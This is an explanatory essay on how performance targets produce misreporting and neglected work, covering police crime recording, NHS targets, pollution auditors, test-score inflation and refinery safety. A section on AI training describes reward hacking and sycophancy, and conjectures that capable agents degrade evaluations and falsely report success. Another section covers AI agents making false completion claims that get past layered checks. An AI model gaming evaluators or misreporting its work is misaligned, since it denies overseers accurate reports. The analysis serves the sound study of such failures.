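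In this model, audits always make the figure more accurate. That may be too optimistic for companies, where managers, auditors and regulators all respond to each other. Ewert and Wagenhofer modelled such a system in *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* and found that stronger enforcement can reduce both the quality of financial reports and the value of the firm, typically when enforcement becomes too strong. This can happen even if enforcement itself costs nothing.

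### AI agents that evaluators score

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to score higher. Reward hacking is when a system gets high scores without doing what its designer wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to this training process.

Wang and Huang's main proof assumes that an output has more than one quality that matters, such as accuracy and clarity, that the evaluation captures fewer qualities than there are, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's resources are limited. It also assumes that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. An evaluated quality has the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its value to the designer, r is the reward the evaluation gives it,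 and λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's actual goal, drives the agent's behaviour. An unevaluated quality has no reward, so its weight is only (1 − λ)w.

From this they prove that the agent puts less effort into unevaluated qualities than the designer would choose with the same resources. Unevaluated qualities have the lowest weight relative to their true value. If the agent put at least as much effort into them as the designer would, it would have to put more into the evaluated ones, and the total would exceed its resources. Because the comparison is with the designer's choice, the result doesn't imply that unevaluated qualities get worse over time. A more capable agent can improve on all of them and still put less effort into some than the designer would.

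Wang and Huang present their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher could deny, but one of them is stronger than it looks. Their proof requires that some qualities have no effect on the score, which doesn't follow from there being fewer scores than qualities. They argue that a single overall score makes matters worse because it compresses many qualities into one number. But if that score gave every quality the same weight as the designer does, the agent could maximise it by doing what the designer wanted. In practice the assumption is easy to believe, since nobody knows how to build a score that weights everything correctly.

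Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, which is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. Developers can often inspect the program that scores an AI system, so they could estimate the index before release. This is harder to do for a human worker's bonus. Suppose λ is 0.5 and three qualities matter equally to the designer. The evaluation rewards pleasing the user at 1.4 times its true value and accuracy at 0.6 times, and it ignores whether the agent mentions its doubts. The indices are then 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts about 62% of its effort into pleasing the user, 27% into accuracy and 11% into mentioning doubts, while the designer wanted a third each. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, in the same way.

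The index is more useful for ranking qualities than for judging any one alone, because the qualities compete for the same resources. Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but if the evaluation rewarded pleasing the user at ten times its value and accuracy at 1.1 times, accuracy would have an index of 1.05 and receive less than 4% of the effort.

Wang and Huang also prove that, for agents that use tools such as a web browser or a payment system, the share of qualities an evaluation checks falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that affect each other. If every tool affects every other, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 20 tools give at least 210. A team that checks five qualities per tool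 would cover 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210. Wang and Huang's claim that the harm therefore grows without limit is less secure, because the proof counts qualities without weighting them by importance, and a sensible team would check the most dangerous combinations first.

The agent described so far neglects whatever the evaluation leaves out, which is distorted behaviour. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would also degrade the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. If this leads an evaluator to record a failure as a success, the figure is false under any rule that counts real successes, and the harm is misreporting. They suggest that beyond some level of capability, a better agent could leave its designer worse off.

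They say they have not proved this, and the gap may be larger than they suggest. In their model, an agent that disabled part of the evaluation would use up resources, lose the reward for the quality that part measured, and gain nothing in return. For the conjecture to hold, the agent would have to get credit for work it had not done, as the safety worker does when she overstates her figure. The model of the safety worker gives a simpler reason to expect the change. If an agent becomes better at producing convincing false results, k falls, and the easiest way to reach a threshold shifts from neglecting uncounted work to misleading the evaluator. Neither model specifies the level of capability at which this would happen.

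### A checklist for a proposed target

Four questions help to predict which harm a target will produce.

1. Is the reward for reaching a threshold, or does it grow with every unit? A threshold is more likely to turn pressure from one harm into the other when somebody tightens the checks. It also matters who proposes the threshold. Jensen (2003) argues that when pay depends on meeting a budget or target, people lie while the organisation is setting it and then game the results. A reward per unit counts as a threshold if managers keep raising it until the figure reaches the level they want.

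2. Who records the result? Misreporting is easiest when the people who stand to gain also make the record, as the English GP practices did when they supplied the figures for their own bonuses. If a machine or an outsider makes the record, staff have fewer cheap ways to falsify it, and more of the pressure will fall on the work itself.

3. How easily would somebody find a false entry? This is k in the model. It depends on whether another record of the same event exists, whether anybody compares the two and what happens to people whose entries don't match. A vague counting rule makes k low, because a flattering figure may not even be provably false.

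4. How much of the purpose is uncounted, and do the same people do that work? If the indicator covers nearly everything that matters, there is little for staff to neglect. If it covers a small part, neglect is a serious risk, especially when counted and uncounted work compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. In that case a strong bonus for the first worker doesn't draw hours away from the second worker's tasks, though managers can still move staff or money between them.

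The last two answers largely determine the prediction.

| | Little of the purpose is uncounted | Much of the purpose is uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| False entries are hard to find | Misreporting | Both harms, with more misreporting |
| False entries are easy to find | Real improvement, or people give up on the target | Distorted behaviour |

The ambulance target belongs in the top right cell, and evidence from the trusts points to both harms. Death rates after heart surgery belong in the bottom right cell, because a death is hard to hide. The predicted harm is that surgeons will refuse risky patients rather than falsify deaths, which fits the disputed evidence from New York.

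## Audits and independent samples that test whether a figure is true

In 2014, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects the police forces of England and Wales, tested the accuracy of their crime figures. Its inspectors examined a sample of recorded crimes and found that officers had put 96% of them in the right category. They also checked calls and incident logs for crimes that had not been recorded. From these, HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimates that the police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year.

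In an audit, an outsider re-examines a sample of recorded cases against the counting rule. This can find miscategorised and invented cases, but finding unrecorded cases takes a source outside the records. Inspectors who check only the categories can therefore think figures nearly perfect when cases are missing.

The best such source is an independent sample, a new measurement of the underlying events that doesn't rely on the reporter's records. HMIC's source was weaker because the police also kept the calls and logs. But a call handler usually opens a log before anyone decides whether to record a crime, so an officer who leaves the crime out of the figures does not remove the log.

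### A procedure for checking a figure

1. Fix the counting rule. The checker finds the version that applied when the events happened, and decides how to treat ambiguous cases before looking at any of them. Otherwise it is tempting to settle each doubtful case in whichever way supports the expected result.

2. Choose the cases. Staff shouldn't be able to prepare for the check. HMIC examined the 12 months to October 2013, a period that ended before it announced the inspection. The list that the checker samples from also matters. HMIC sampled incidents by the code they had when a call handler opened them. If an officer later closed a burglary as a "suspicious incident", a sample of incidents closed as burglaries would have missed it.

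3. Re-code blind. The checker classifies each case from the original evidence, such as a recording of the call, without seeing the reported category or knowing whether the case counts towards a target. A second person should re-code some of the same cases, because honest people disagree. If two checkers disagree about 4% of cases, a 4% difference from the reporter's codes is little evidence of misreporting. HMIC had experts from outside the audit team review the results and let each police force dispute them, but kept the final decision for itself.

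4. Look for missing events. The checker starts from traces that exist whether or not the reporter records the event, such as phone calls, hospital visits, insurance claims or complaints, and follows each one forward to see whether it reached the figure. Cases that entered the records and later left them need checking too. HMIC reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 involving rape.

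5. Set the consequences beforehand. The organisation should correct the figure whatever the cause of the error, but what happens to staff should depend on the cause. HMIC put 72% of the recording errors down to poor knowledge of the rules and weak supervision, and found little hard evidence of deliberate manipulation. Training would do more about such errors than punishment.

One round of checking is rarely enough. HMIC reported that earlier audits of police records had produced short bursts of effort but no lasting change.

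### How many records to check

Suppose 2% of the entries in a set of records are wrong, and a checker draws 150 of them at random. Each entry has a 98% chance of being right, so the chance that all 150 are right is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one wrong entry is therefore about 95%. In general, if a share p of the entries is wrong, n random checks will find at least one error with this probability:

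1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every wrong entry. If the checker spots only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%.

Records can contain errors even when a sample of them has none. The highest error rate that is still plausible is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n. After 150 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as 2%, and after 300 it could be 1%. The total number of records hardly affects these limits, provided it is many times larger than the sample.

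Whether 2% is low enough depends on how close the result is to a threshold. If an ambulance trust with the 75% target reported 76%, but staff had changed 2% of all its times from misses to successes, the true result was 74%, below the target. The table gives the lowest reported result that would show a trust had reached 75% even if every wrong entry had turned a miss into a success.

| Random checks, all clean | Highest plausible error rate | Lowest reported result that establishes 75% |
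|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 85% |
| 150 | 2% | 77% |
| 300 | 1% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 75.3% |

A trust that reports 85% therefore needs 30 checks with no errors, while one reporting 76% needs 300. An auditor who checks the same number of records everywhere will check too many at trusts far above the threshold and too few at those just above it.

When a sample contains errors, the estimated error rate is less precise than people tend to expect. If 3 of 150 sampled entries are wrong, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4% and 6%.

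A national audit may also include too few cases from a single organisation to give a precise result for it. Estimating one police force's recording rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 290 crimes if the rate is about 75%, as HMIC assumed when planning its audit. Doing this for all 43 forces would take more than 12,000 crimes, and HMIC had the resources to sample only 6,880. It therefore treated the results for individual forces only as indications, although its estimate of 19% is firm for England and Wales as a whole.

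A national trend can be sound even when some of the organisations in it misreport their figures. The Audit Commission, a public body that audited local services in England, made spot checks on the quality of data at 55 NHS trusts. According to Bevan and Hood, it concluded that the errors did not undermine the overall trends reported nationally. A few trusts could still have misreported seriously. If three of 55 equally large trusts each overstate their results by ten percentage points, the average rises by only about half a point. A reliable average therefore did not guarantee that each trust's star rating was fair.

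### Random and targeted checks

A random sample gives every record a known chance of selection, so the checker can estimate what share of all the records is wrong. Staff also can't predict which records the checker will pick. But when false entries are rare, most random checks find none.

A targeted check examines the entries most likely to be false, such as results just inside a threshold, entries changed after the event, or sudden improvements with no obvious cause. It usually finds more errors for the same effort, but the error rate among flagged records is a poor guide to the overall rate. If 40% of flagged records are false, the rate for all records could be 1% or 20%.

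In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt studied cheating by teachers in Chicago, where schools faced penalties for poor test results. They looked for classrooms where scores had risen unexpectedly and answers formed suspicious patterns, such as identical strings from several pupils. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. At that rate, a random sample of 150 classrooms would contain only about seven cases on average.

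*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) reports on a second test given in more than 100 classrooms, which the Chicago school system let the researchers choose. They chose some classrooms because they suspected cheating, some because students had made large gains without suspicious answers, and some at random. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, while the others kept their gains.

The second test was an independent sample because it measured the pupils' knowledge again. Re-marking the original answer sheets would have confirmed the scores if a teacher had corrected the answers neatly. The comparison classrooms mattered because pupils might try less hard on a test that doesn't count, which would lower scores even where nobody had cheated. Scores held up in those classrooms, so lower effort could not explain the fall in the suspected ones. The comparison also protected good teachers,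 whose large gains would have looked suspicious to anyone who examined only the scores.

A checker can also sample some groups more heavily than others and still estimate the overall error rate by weighting the results. Robbery and sexual offences each make up about 2% of recorded crime in England and Wales, so a simple random sample of 6,000 crimes would contain only about 120 of each. HMIC took a larger share of the rare types and then weighted the results. For example, suppose 90% of all records are routine and 10% are complex, and the checker examines 100 of each. If 10 routine records and 50 complex ones are wrong, the raw error rate in the sample is 30%. Weighting each group by its share of all records gives an estimate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%.

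For most organisations, it makes sense to split the budget between random and targeted checks and to report the two results separately. The random checks give the error rate and can also reveal a form of misreporting that nobody had thought to look for.

### Estimating how many events nobody recorded

A checker with two separate sources on the same kind of event can use the overlap between them to estimate how many events both missed. For example, a hospital's reporting system might contain 80 medication errors from one month, while a review of patients' notes finds 50. By comparing dates and patients, the checker finds that 20 errors appear in both.

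The reporting system contains 20 of the 50 errors that the review found, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the errors, and it contains 80, there must have been 200. In one step:

80 × 50 / 20 = 200

The two sources together contain 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 different errors, so an estimated 90 are in neither. If the hospital publishes the 80, it reports about 40% of the estimated 200 errors. With an overlap of 20, that estimate could be off by roughly 50 errors either way, even under ideal conditions.

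The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an error in one source is no more or less likely to appear in the other. This is often false, because serious errors are easier to notice. Suppose there were 100 serious errors and 200 minor ones, and each source found 60% of the serious errors and 10% of the minor ones. Each source would contain 80 errors and about 38 would appear in both, so the formula would give 80 × 80 / 38, or about 168, when the true total is 300. The estimate is too low because both sources tend to miss the errors that are hard to notice, so they overlap more and each looks more complete than it is.

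Doing the calculation separately for each group removes this bias. The serious errors give 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 and the minor ones give 20 × 20 / 2 = 200. But the second estimate is based on an overlap of only two errors, so in practice it would be very uncertain.

The bias goes the other way when appearing in one source makes an event less likely to appear in the other. For example, a nurse who has already reported an error might not write it in the patient's notes. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the checker fails to match five of the 20 shared errors because somebody wrote down the wrong date, the estimate rises from 200 to about 267.

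The official US survey of workplace injuries relies on employers' records, and employers may have reasons to leave injuries out. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched the survey's Michigan cases with other sources, including workers' compensation claims. They found that the national system missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses, and up to 68% after estimating the cases missing from every source. If severe injuries were more likely to appear in all the sources, the real gap was larger. But mismatched records would make the gap look larger than it was, and some of it may reflect differences in what each source covers.

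HMIC's estimate of 19% is probably too low. The calls and logs it checked covered only the routes through which 92% of recorded crime had arrived. The rest came mainly from people who spoke to an officer on patrol or at a front desk, and from specialist units such as those that investigate rape. A small check suggested that recording was worse on these routes. They may also account for more than 8% of reported crime, because the 92% counts only crimes that the police recorded, and officers on patrol may have written down few of the crimes they were told about.

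A survey of the public can find crimes that victims reported but the police didn't record. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people in about 35,000 households a year, whether or not they have contacted the police. Its total includes crimes that nobody reported, so a gap between the survey and the police figures doesn't by itself show misreporting. The checker has to ask victims whether they told the police, and compare only the crimes they reported with the police figures.

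### Auditors who depend on the people they check

An audit is of little use if the auditor has a reason to approve false figures. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting plants must hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, which can give the auditor such a reason despite several safeguards. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports.

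Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and they randomly selected about half of the plants for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
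- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

The other plants kept the existing system, and the researchers also made back-checks at some of them. Auditors reported that 73% of these plants were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particulate matter (tiny particles in smoke), and that only 7% exceeded it. In the back-checks, 19% were in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

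The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as the ambulance times clustered at eight minutes. The back-checks found no such cluster in the true readings, which ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were cleaning their emissions only as much as the law required. Some plants were far cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because inventing an ordinary passing figure cost less than measuring an excellent one. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

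Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of their particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

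Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants improved. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this with the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average fall also depends on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall was 0.11 standard deviations.

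The experiment can't establish which of the four changes mattered most, because every selected plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. But each change may need the others to work. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the back-checks, and auditors could keep a higher fee and go on inventing readings if nobody checked them.

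The researchers' method of scoring accuracy is useful elsewhere. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest reading will often differ from a back-check ten days later, and a single mismatch proves very little. The researchers therefore averaged the differences over many readings and pollutants. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a plain average, so an auditor who reported one pollutant far too low and another far too high could look accurate. A checker should therefore look at the size of each difference as well as the average.

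Independence matters inside an organisation too. Each English and Welsh police force has a registrar who oversees how officers record crime. HMIC recommended that registrars report directly to the deputy chief constable, and said that their managers should have no responsibility for the force's crime performance. Bevan and Hood complained of a growing "audit hole" in the NHS after responsibility for checking data passed from the Audit Commission to a regulator without staff on the ground in hospitals. Officials planned to rely more on statistics to test the quality of other statistics, although site visits had uncovered the altered ambulance times. Bevan and Hood called for an independent body to investigate reported improvements.

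### Combining several checks

An organisation that can't afford one very good check may be able to afford several weak ones. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, studies this for AI agents that report whether they have completed a task, though the argument applies equally to people. Suppose three checks catch 50%, 40% and 30% of false claims. If they work independently, a false claim gets past all of them with this probability:

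0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Together, the independent checks catch 79% of false claims, although the best of them catches only half. Each additional independent check further reduces the share that gets through.

This assumes that the checks are independent, but they often share a source. If three reviewers all read the agent's own summary of its work, a convincing false summary may fool them all. In the worst case, the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first one missed, and half of the false claims get through instead of 21%. Su also assumes that the agent gains nothing from a claim that a check exposes, and that the detection rates stay the same when the agent learns how the checks work. As Su acknowledges, independence fails if the agent can influence which check examines its claim. Choosing at random which claims to check makes that harder.

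Su uses the product of the miss rates as an upper limit on the share of claimed successes that are false. That limit can fail if the organisation removes the false claims it catches, as it does in Su's model. Suppose an agent claims 100 successes, 90 of them falsely, and the checks catch 80% of the false claims. Removing those 72 leaves 18 false claims and 10 true ones, so about 64% of the remaining claims are false, although only 20% of the false claims got through. The limit does hold for undetected false claims as a share of all submitted claims. An organisation should therefore publish how many claims it rejected as well as how many it accepted, because if it rejected most of them, it has little reason to trust the rest.

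The experimental support is also thin. In Su's simulation, false claims made up 11.5% of all claimed successes under the full system and 13.7% without verification. Su presented a performance review based on several measures as the practical application of the theorem, but replacing it with a review based on a single measure raised the share only to 11.7%. The multiplication is a reasonable guide to how much several checks might achieve, but an organisation should test the combination by planting known false claims and counting how many get through.

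### Penalties for hiding and protection for reporting

People who know about an unrecorded event are often the only ones who can reveal it, and whether they do depends on the consequences for them. Suppose a nurse loses a £500 bonus if she reports a medication error, and an error she hides has a 10% chance of being discovered. The penalty for hiding it must exceed £5,000 to make reporting cheaper for her. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed £1,000. If reporting costs her nothing, almost any penalty for hiding the error is enough.

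An organisation can encourage honest reports by punishing concealment, detecting it more often, or making it safe to report. Punishing the errors themselves works against all three because it increases the penalty for honesty. Under a threshold target, stronger audits can also draw time away from work the target doesn't count, as they did for the safety worker in the earlier model.

Aviation has protected people who report errors for decades. Pilots in the United States can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalties for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An organisation that copies the system should likewise exclude falsified records, or a person who invented figures could escape the consequences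 by confessing just before an audit.

*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compares official injury records with workers' own accounts at 38 contractors on a large construction site. Contractors with a poor safety climate, meaning that workers did not think management took safety seriously, had failed to report 81% of the injuries they should have reported, compared with 47% at those with a good climate. A contractor with a lower official injury rate than another may therefore have a higher true rate. The comparison can't prove that the climate caused the difference in reporting.

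The police inspection shows how hard it is to learn about pressure from people who may fear the consequences of speaking. More than 17,000 police officers and staff answered HMIC's confidential survey. According to the trade outlet Public Sector Executive, 39% of those who made decisions about recording crime reported performance and other pressures. Many respondents made allegations, but nobody came forward with firm evidence. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the 39% is not a reliable estimate for the whole service. Police leaders accepted part of the criticism. BBC News' *Police fail to record one in five of all crimes* reports that the Association of Chief Police Officers blamed under-recording on workload, a target culture and inadequate supervision.

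More honest reporting makes the figures look worse at first. If a police force that has recorded 81% of reported crimes starts to record all of them, its published crime figure rises by about 23% even though no more crimes have happened. A chief constable whose job depends on falling crime has a strong reason to prevent this. An organisation can reduce the problem by publishing an estimate of completeness beside the count and treating the first honest figure as a new starting point instead of comparing it with the old ones.

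Pressure to record more can also lead to over-recording. South Wales Police moved many recording decisions to the staff who answered calls, so that they could record crimes sooner. At first the staff recorded too much, and officers later cancelled almost 10% of the crimes that staff had classified between 15 and 30 minutes after the report. The rate peaked at 28% for violence with injury. Across England and Wales, the police cancelled about 3% of recorded crimes. HMIC's national audit had not looked for incidents that officers wrongly recorded as crimes, because earlier checks of almost 3,000 incidents had found none. That omission was reasonable while the pressure was to keep crimes out of the figures, but once an organisation rewards staff for recording more, its checkers have to look for invented and misclassified cases as well as missing ones.

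## Broader measurement that shows what a figure leaves out

Suppose an auditor had checked the waiting time of every new patient at the Bristol eye clinics and found no errors. The audit would still have missed the patients who lost their sight, because they were waiting for follow-up appointments and the target covered only new patients. An independent telephone survey of new patients would also have confirmed the published figure and missed these patients.

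Even a perfect audit therefore can't find neglected work that the counting rule leaves out. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reports that the MPs who published the Bristol evidence that year found that targets were distorting public services' priorities and had led to manipulated statistics. According to BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003), the MPs wanted an independent body to check whether organisations had met their targets. Such a body might have caught the manipulation, but the MPs learned about the Bristol patients from evidence given by the hospital's clinical director, Richard Harrad.

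### Finding the neglected work

Someone who sets or reviews a target can look for neglected work in four steps, shown here for an eye clinic with a target for how long new patients wait.

1. Write down the purpose without mentioning the indicator. The clinic exists so that patients keep as much of their sight as treatment can save. Manheim warns that no metric can capture a goal that its designers disagree about, so this is the time to settle any disagreement.

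2. List what the indicator omits. It helps to consider other people, other times, the stages before and after the counted event, and the quality of the work. The new-patient target omits follow-up appointments and the quality of the first appointment. It also omits differences within the limit. Bevan and Hood note that a threshold gives an organisation that is beating its target a reason to slip back towards it, so a clinic with a 13-week limit could let its average wait grow from six weeks to 12 without penalty.

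3. Name who would lose if effort moved. One way to find out is to ask staff where they would get the extra hours if they had to reach the target next month. At an eye clinic the hours would probably come from follow-up appointments, and many of those patients have glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. HSSIB's *Lack of timely monitoring of patients with glaucoma*, a report by England's health safety investigators, explains that people with early glaucoma typically don't know they have it and that the damage is permanent. Complaints would therefore come too late to be a useful warning.

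4. Choose a companion measure for each serious loss. A companion measure covers something that the first indicator leaves out, and people read the two together. Somebody should record its level before the target takes effect and decide how large a change would prompt an investigation.

Loss of sight would have been a poor companion measure in Bristol. Harrad said that the hospital cancelled more than 1,000 appointments a month and that some patients had waited 20 months beyond their planned date. The 25 known cases of lost vision in two years amount to about one for every thousand cancellations, and each could be counted only after the patient had been harmed. The length of the delays would have given an earlier warning, based on many more cases.

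*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for driverless vehicles. Lagging measures record harm that has already happened, such as collisions, and leading measures record events that could lead to harm, such as near misses. It recommends using both, because leading measures provide far more data, but nobody can know before vehicles are on the road how closely a given leading measure follows the actual risk.

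Sometimes the best companion measure is the original indicator split into parts. Suppose a driverless fleet has one collision per million kilometres on quiet roads and five on busy ones, and drives equally on both. Its overall rate is three. The next year both rates rise by a fifth, to 1.2 and 6, but the operator does 90% of its driving on quiet roads. The overall rate is now 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.68, so it has almost halved even though the cars have become more dangerous on both types of road. Publishing the two rates separately would show that both had risen.

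Splitting the figure also shows who faces the remaining risk. Perren and colleagues cite a recommendation by Britain's law commissions that vehicles which are safer overall should not be more dangerous for one group, such as pedestrians.

### Eye clinics after Bristol

Hospitals continued to neglect follow-up patients under a later target, which gave them 18 weeks to start treating a newly referred patient. HSSIB found that this target had led hospitals to put new patients ahead of follow-up patients. It describes a 34-year-old woman with glaucoma who was due to be seen again in about two months, in early 2017, but waited nearly eight. Delays in her care eventually totalled 11 months, by which time she was severely sight impaired.

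The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Measuring follow up timeliness and risk for performance reporting improvement actions* (2021) recommends a companion measure, the percentage of appointments that take place within 25% of the intended interval. A patient due back in two months would have to be seen within two and a half months. The calculation includes delays caused by the hospital's own cancellations, so rebooking an appointment doesn't reset the delay.

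This measure also has a gap if a clinic calculates it only from appointments that took place. Suppose 100 patients need follow-up, 40 of them are already overdue, and the clinic has 60 appointments. If it sees the 60 who are still on time, it reports 100% on time, and the 40 overdue patients don't appear in the figure. If it sees the 40 overdue patients first and then 20 others, it reports 33%, even though it has done more for the patients at risk.

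The obvious remedy is to publish the number of patients still waiting and how late they are. University Hospitals Bristol (2019), which reported that 23,392 eye patients needed a follow-up appointment, had the opposite gap. It said it held data on the position at the end of each month, but none on actual appointments.

A companion measure also depends on somebody collecting it. HSSIB found that few eye services submitted the follow-up data that national bodies had asked for, and recommended making some of these submissions compulsory. Collecting the data wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because clinics had too little capacity and the NHS paid them less for a follow-up appointment than for a first one. Bristol's managers evidently knew about the danger long after the parliamentary inquiry, since in June 2018 University Hospitals Bristol registered a risk that delayed follow-ups would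 cause irreversible and preventable loss of vision.

### A second test of the same skill

Some of the clearest measurements of distorted behaviour come from schools, because researchers can give pupils another test of the same subject. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, high-poverty urban school district in the United States, which they promised not to name. The district published each school's results, and people there saw the test as high-stakes. It used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and switched to another in 1987.

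Third-grade maths scores fell by about half a school year when a new test replaced the old one. By 1990 they had recovered, and the median school was about six months of schooling above the national average. The researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored about four months lower on it than in 1986. Against up-to-date national norms, its score was only about average, six months lower than on the new test.

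Those comparisons are between schools, but about 750 pupils also took both tests in 1990. In maths, the median pupil scored at the 67th national percentile on the district's test and the 51st on the old one.

As with the Chicago retests, pupils may have scored lower because the test didn't count and they made less effort. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a parallel form of the district's own test, with different questions of the same type, a few weeks after the official one. This form didn't count either, yet the median maths score was at the 78th percentile on both. Only about 135 pupils took part, and practice from the first test could have hidden some loss of effort, but low motivation is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 percentile points.

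The parallel form, an independent sample, confirmed that the district's scores were true results for that kind of test. The old test, a companion measure, showed that those results were a weaker guide to pupils' maths than the public would assume. Both checks were needed to identify the harm as distorted behaviour.

The old test was the official one until 1986, so teachers had probably prepared pupils for it too. The four-month fall on it therefore doesn't show that pupils knew less maths than in 1986. Scores seem to have been higher on whichever test was official at the time.

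Reading results were less consistent. Median pupils did about as well on the old reading test as on the new one, but scored seven percentile points lower on a test the researchers wrote to cover the same content in a different format. These findings were also preliminary and covered only one age group. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on inflated scores, objects that the evidence consists largely of a few items, including this study of an unidentified district with unidentified tests.

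Texas's state test affected whether pupils graduated and how principals and teachers were judged, and scores rose so quickly that people called it the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test on which nobody's job depends. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), depending on the pupils' ethnic group, while scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 to 0.15. For comparison, teaching pupils in small classes in Tennessee raised reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

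Texas pupils did improve, but the state test exaggerated how much. Fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole, and the gains on the state test were much larger still. Klein and colleagues add that low effort on NAEP should be fairly constant from year to year, so it wouldn't distort a comparison of gains.

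A second test provides stronger evidence than a survey of teachers. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky teachers attributed early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. This is suggestive, but *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that policymakers may discount such surveys if they think teachers are resisting accountability.

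However, a second test takes time from pupils and can be hard to interpret. A gap between two tests might mean that one covers material the other doesn't, so the first step is to compare their content. NAEP also gives no results for individual schools, so it can't show which schools in Texas had improved and which had mainly prepared for the state test.

### Injury rates at Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Staff restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. BP appointed an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistakenly treated improving personal-injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

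Personal-injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents rather than process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. Getting workers to wear gloves and hold handrails can reduce injuries without making an explosion any less likely.

Even a perfectly recorded injury rate would reveal little about the risk of a major explosion. Suppose a refinery has 30 injuries in an ordinary year, and neglected maintenance raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. In 49 years out of 50, no explosion will happen and the count will stay at about 30. Counting overdue equipment inspections, safety alarms that fail when tested and small leaks of flammable material, as well as injuries, could show the danger earlier.

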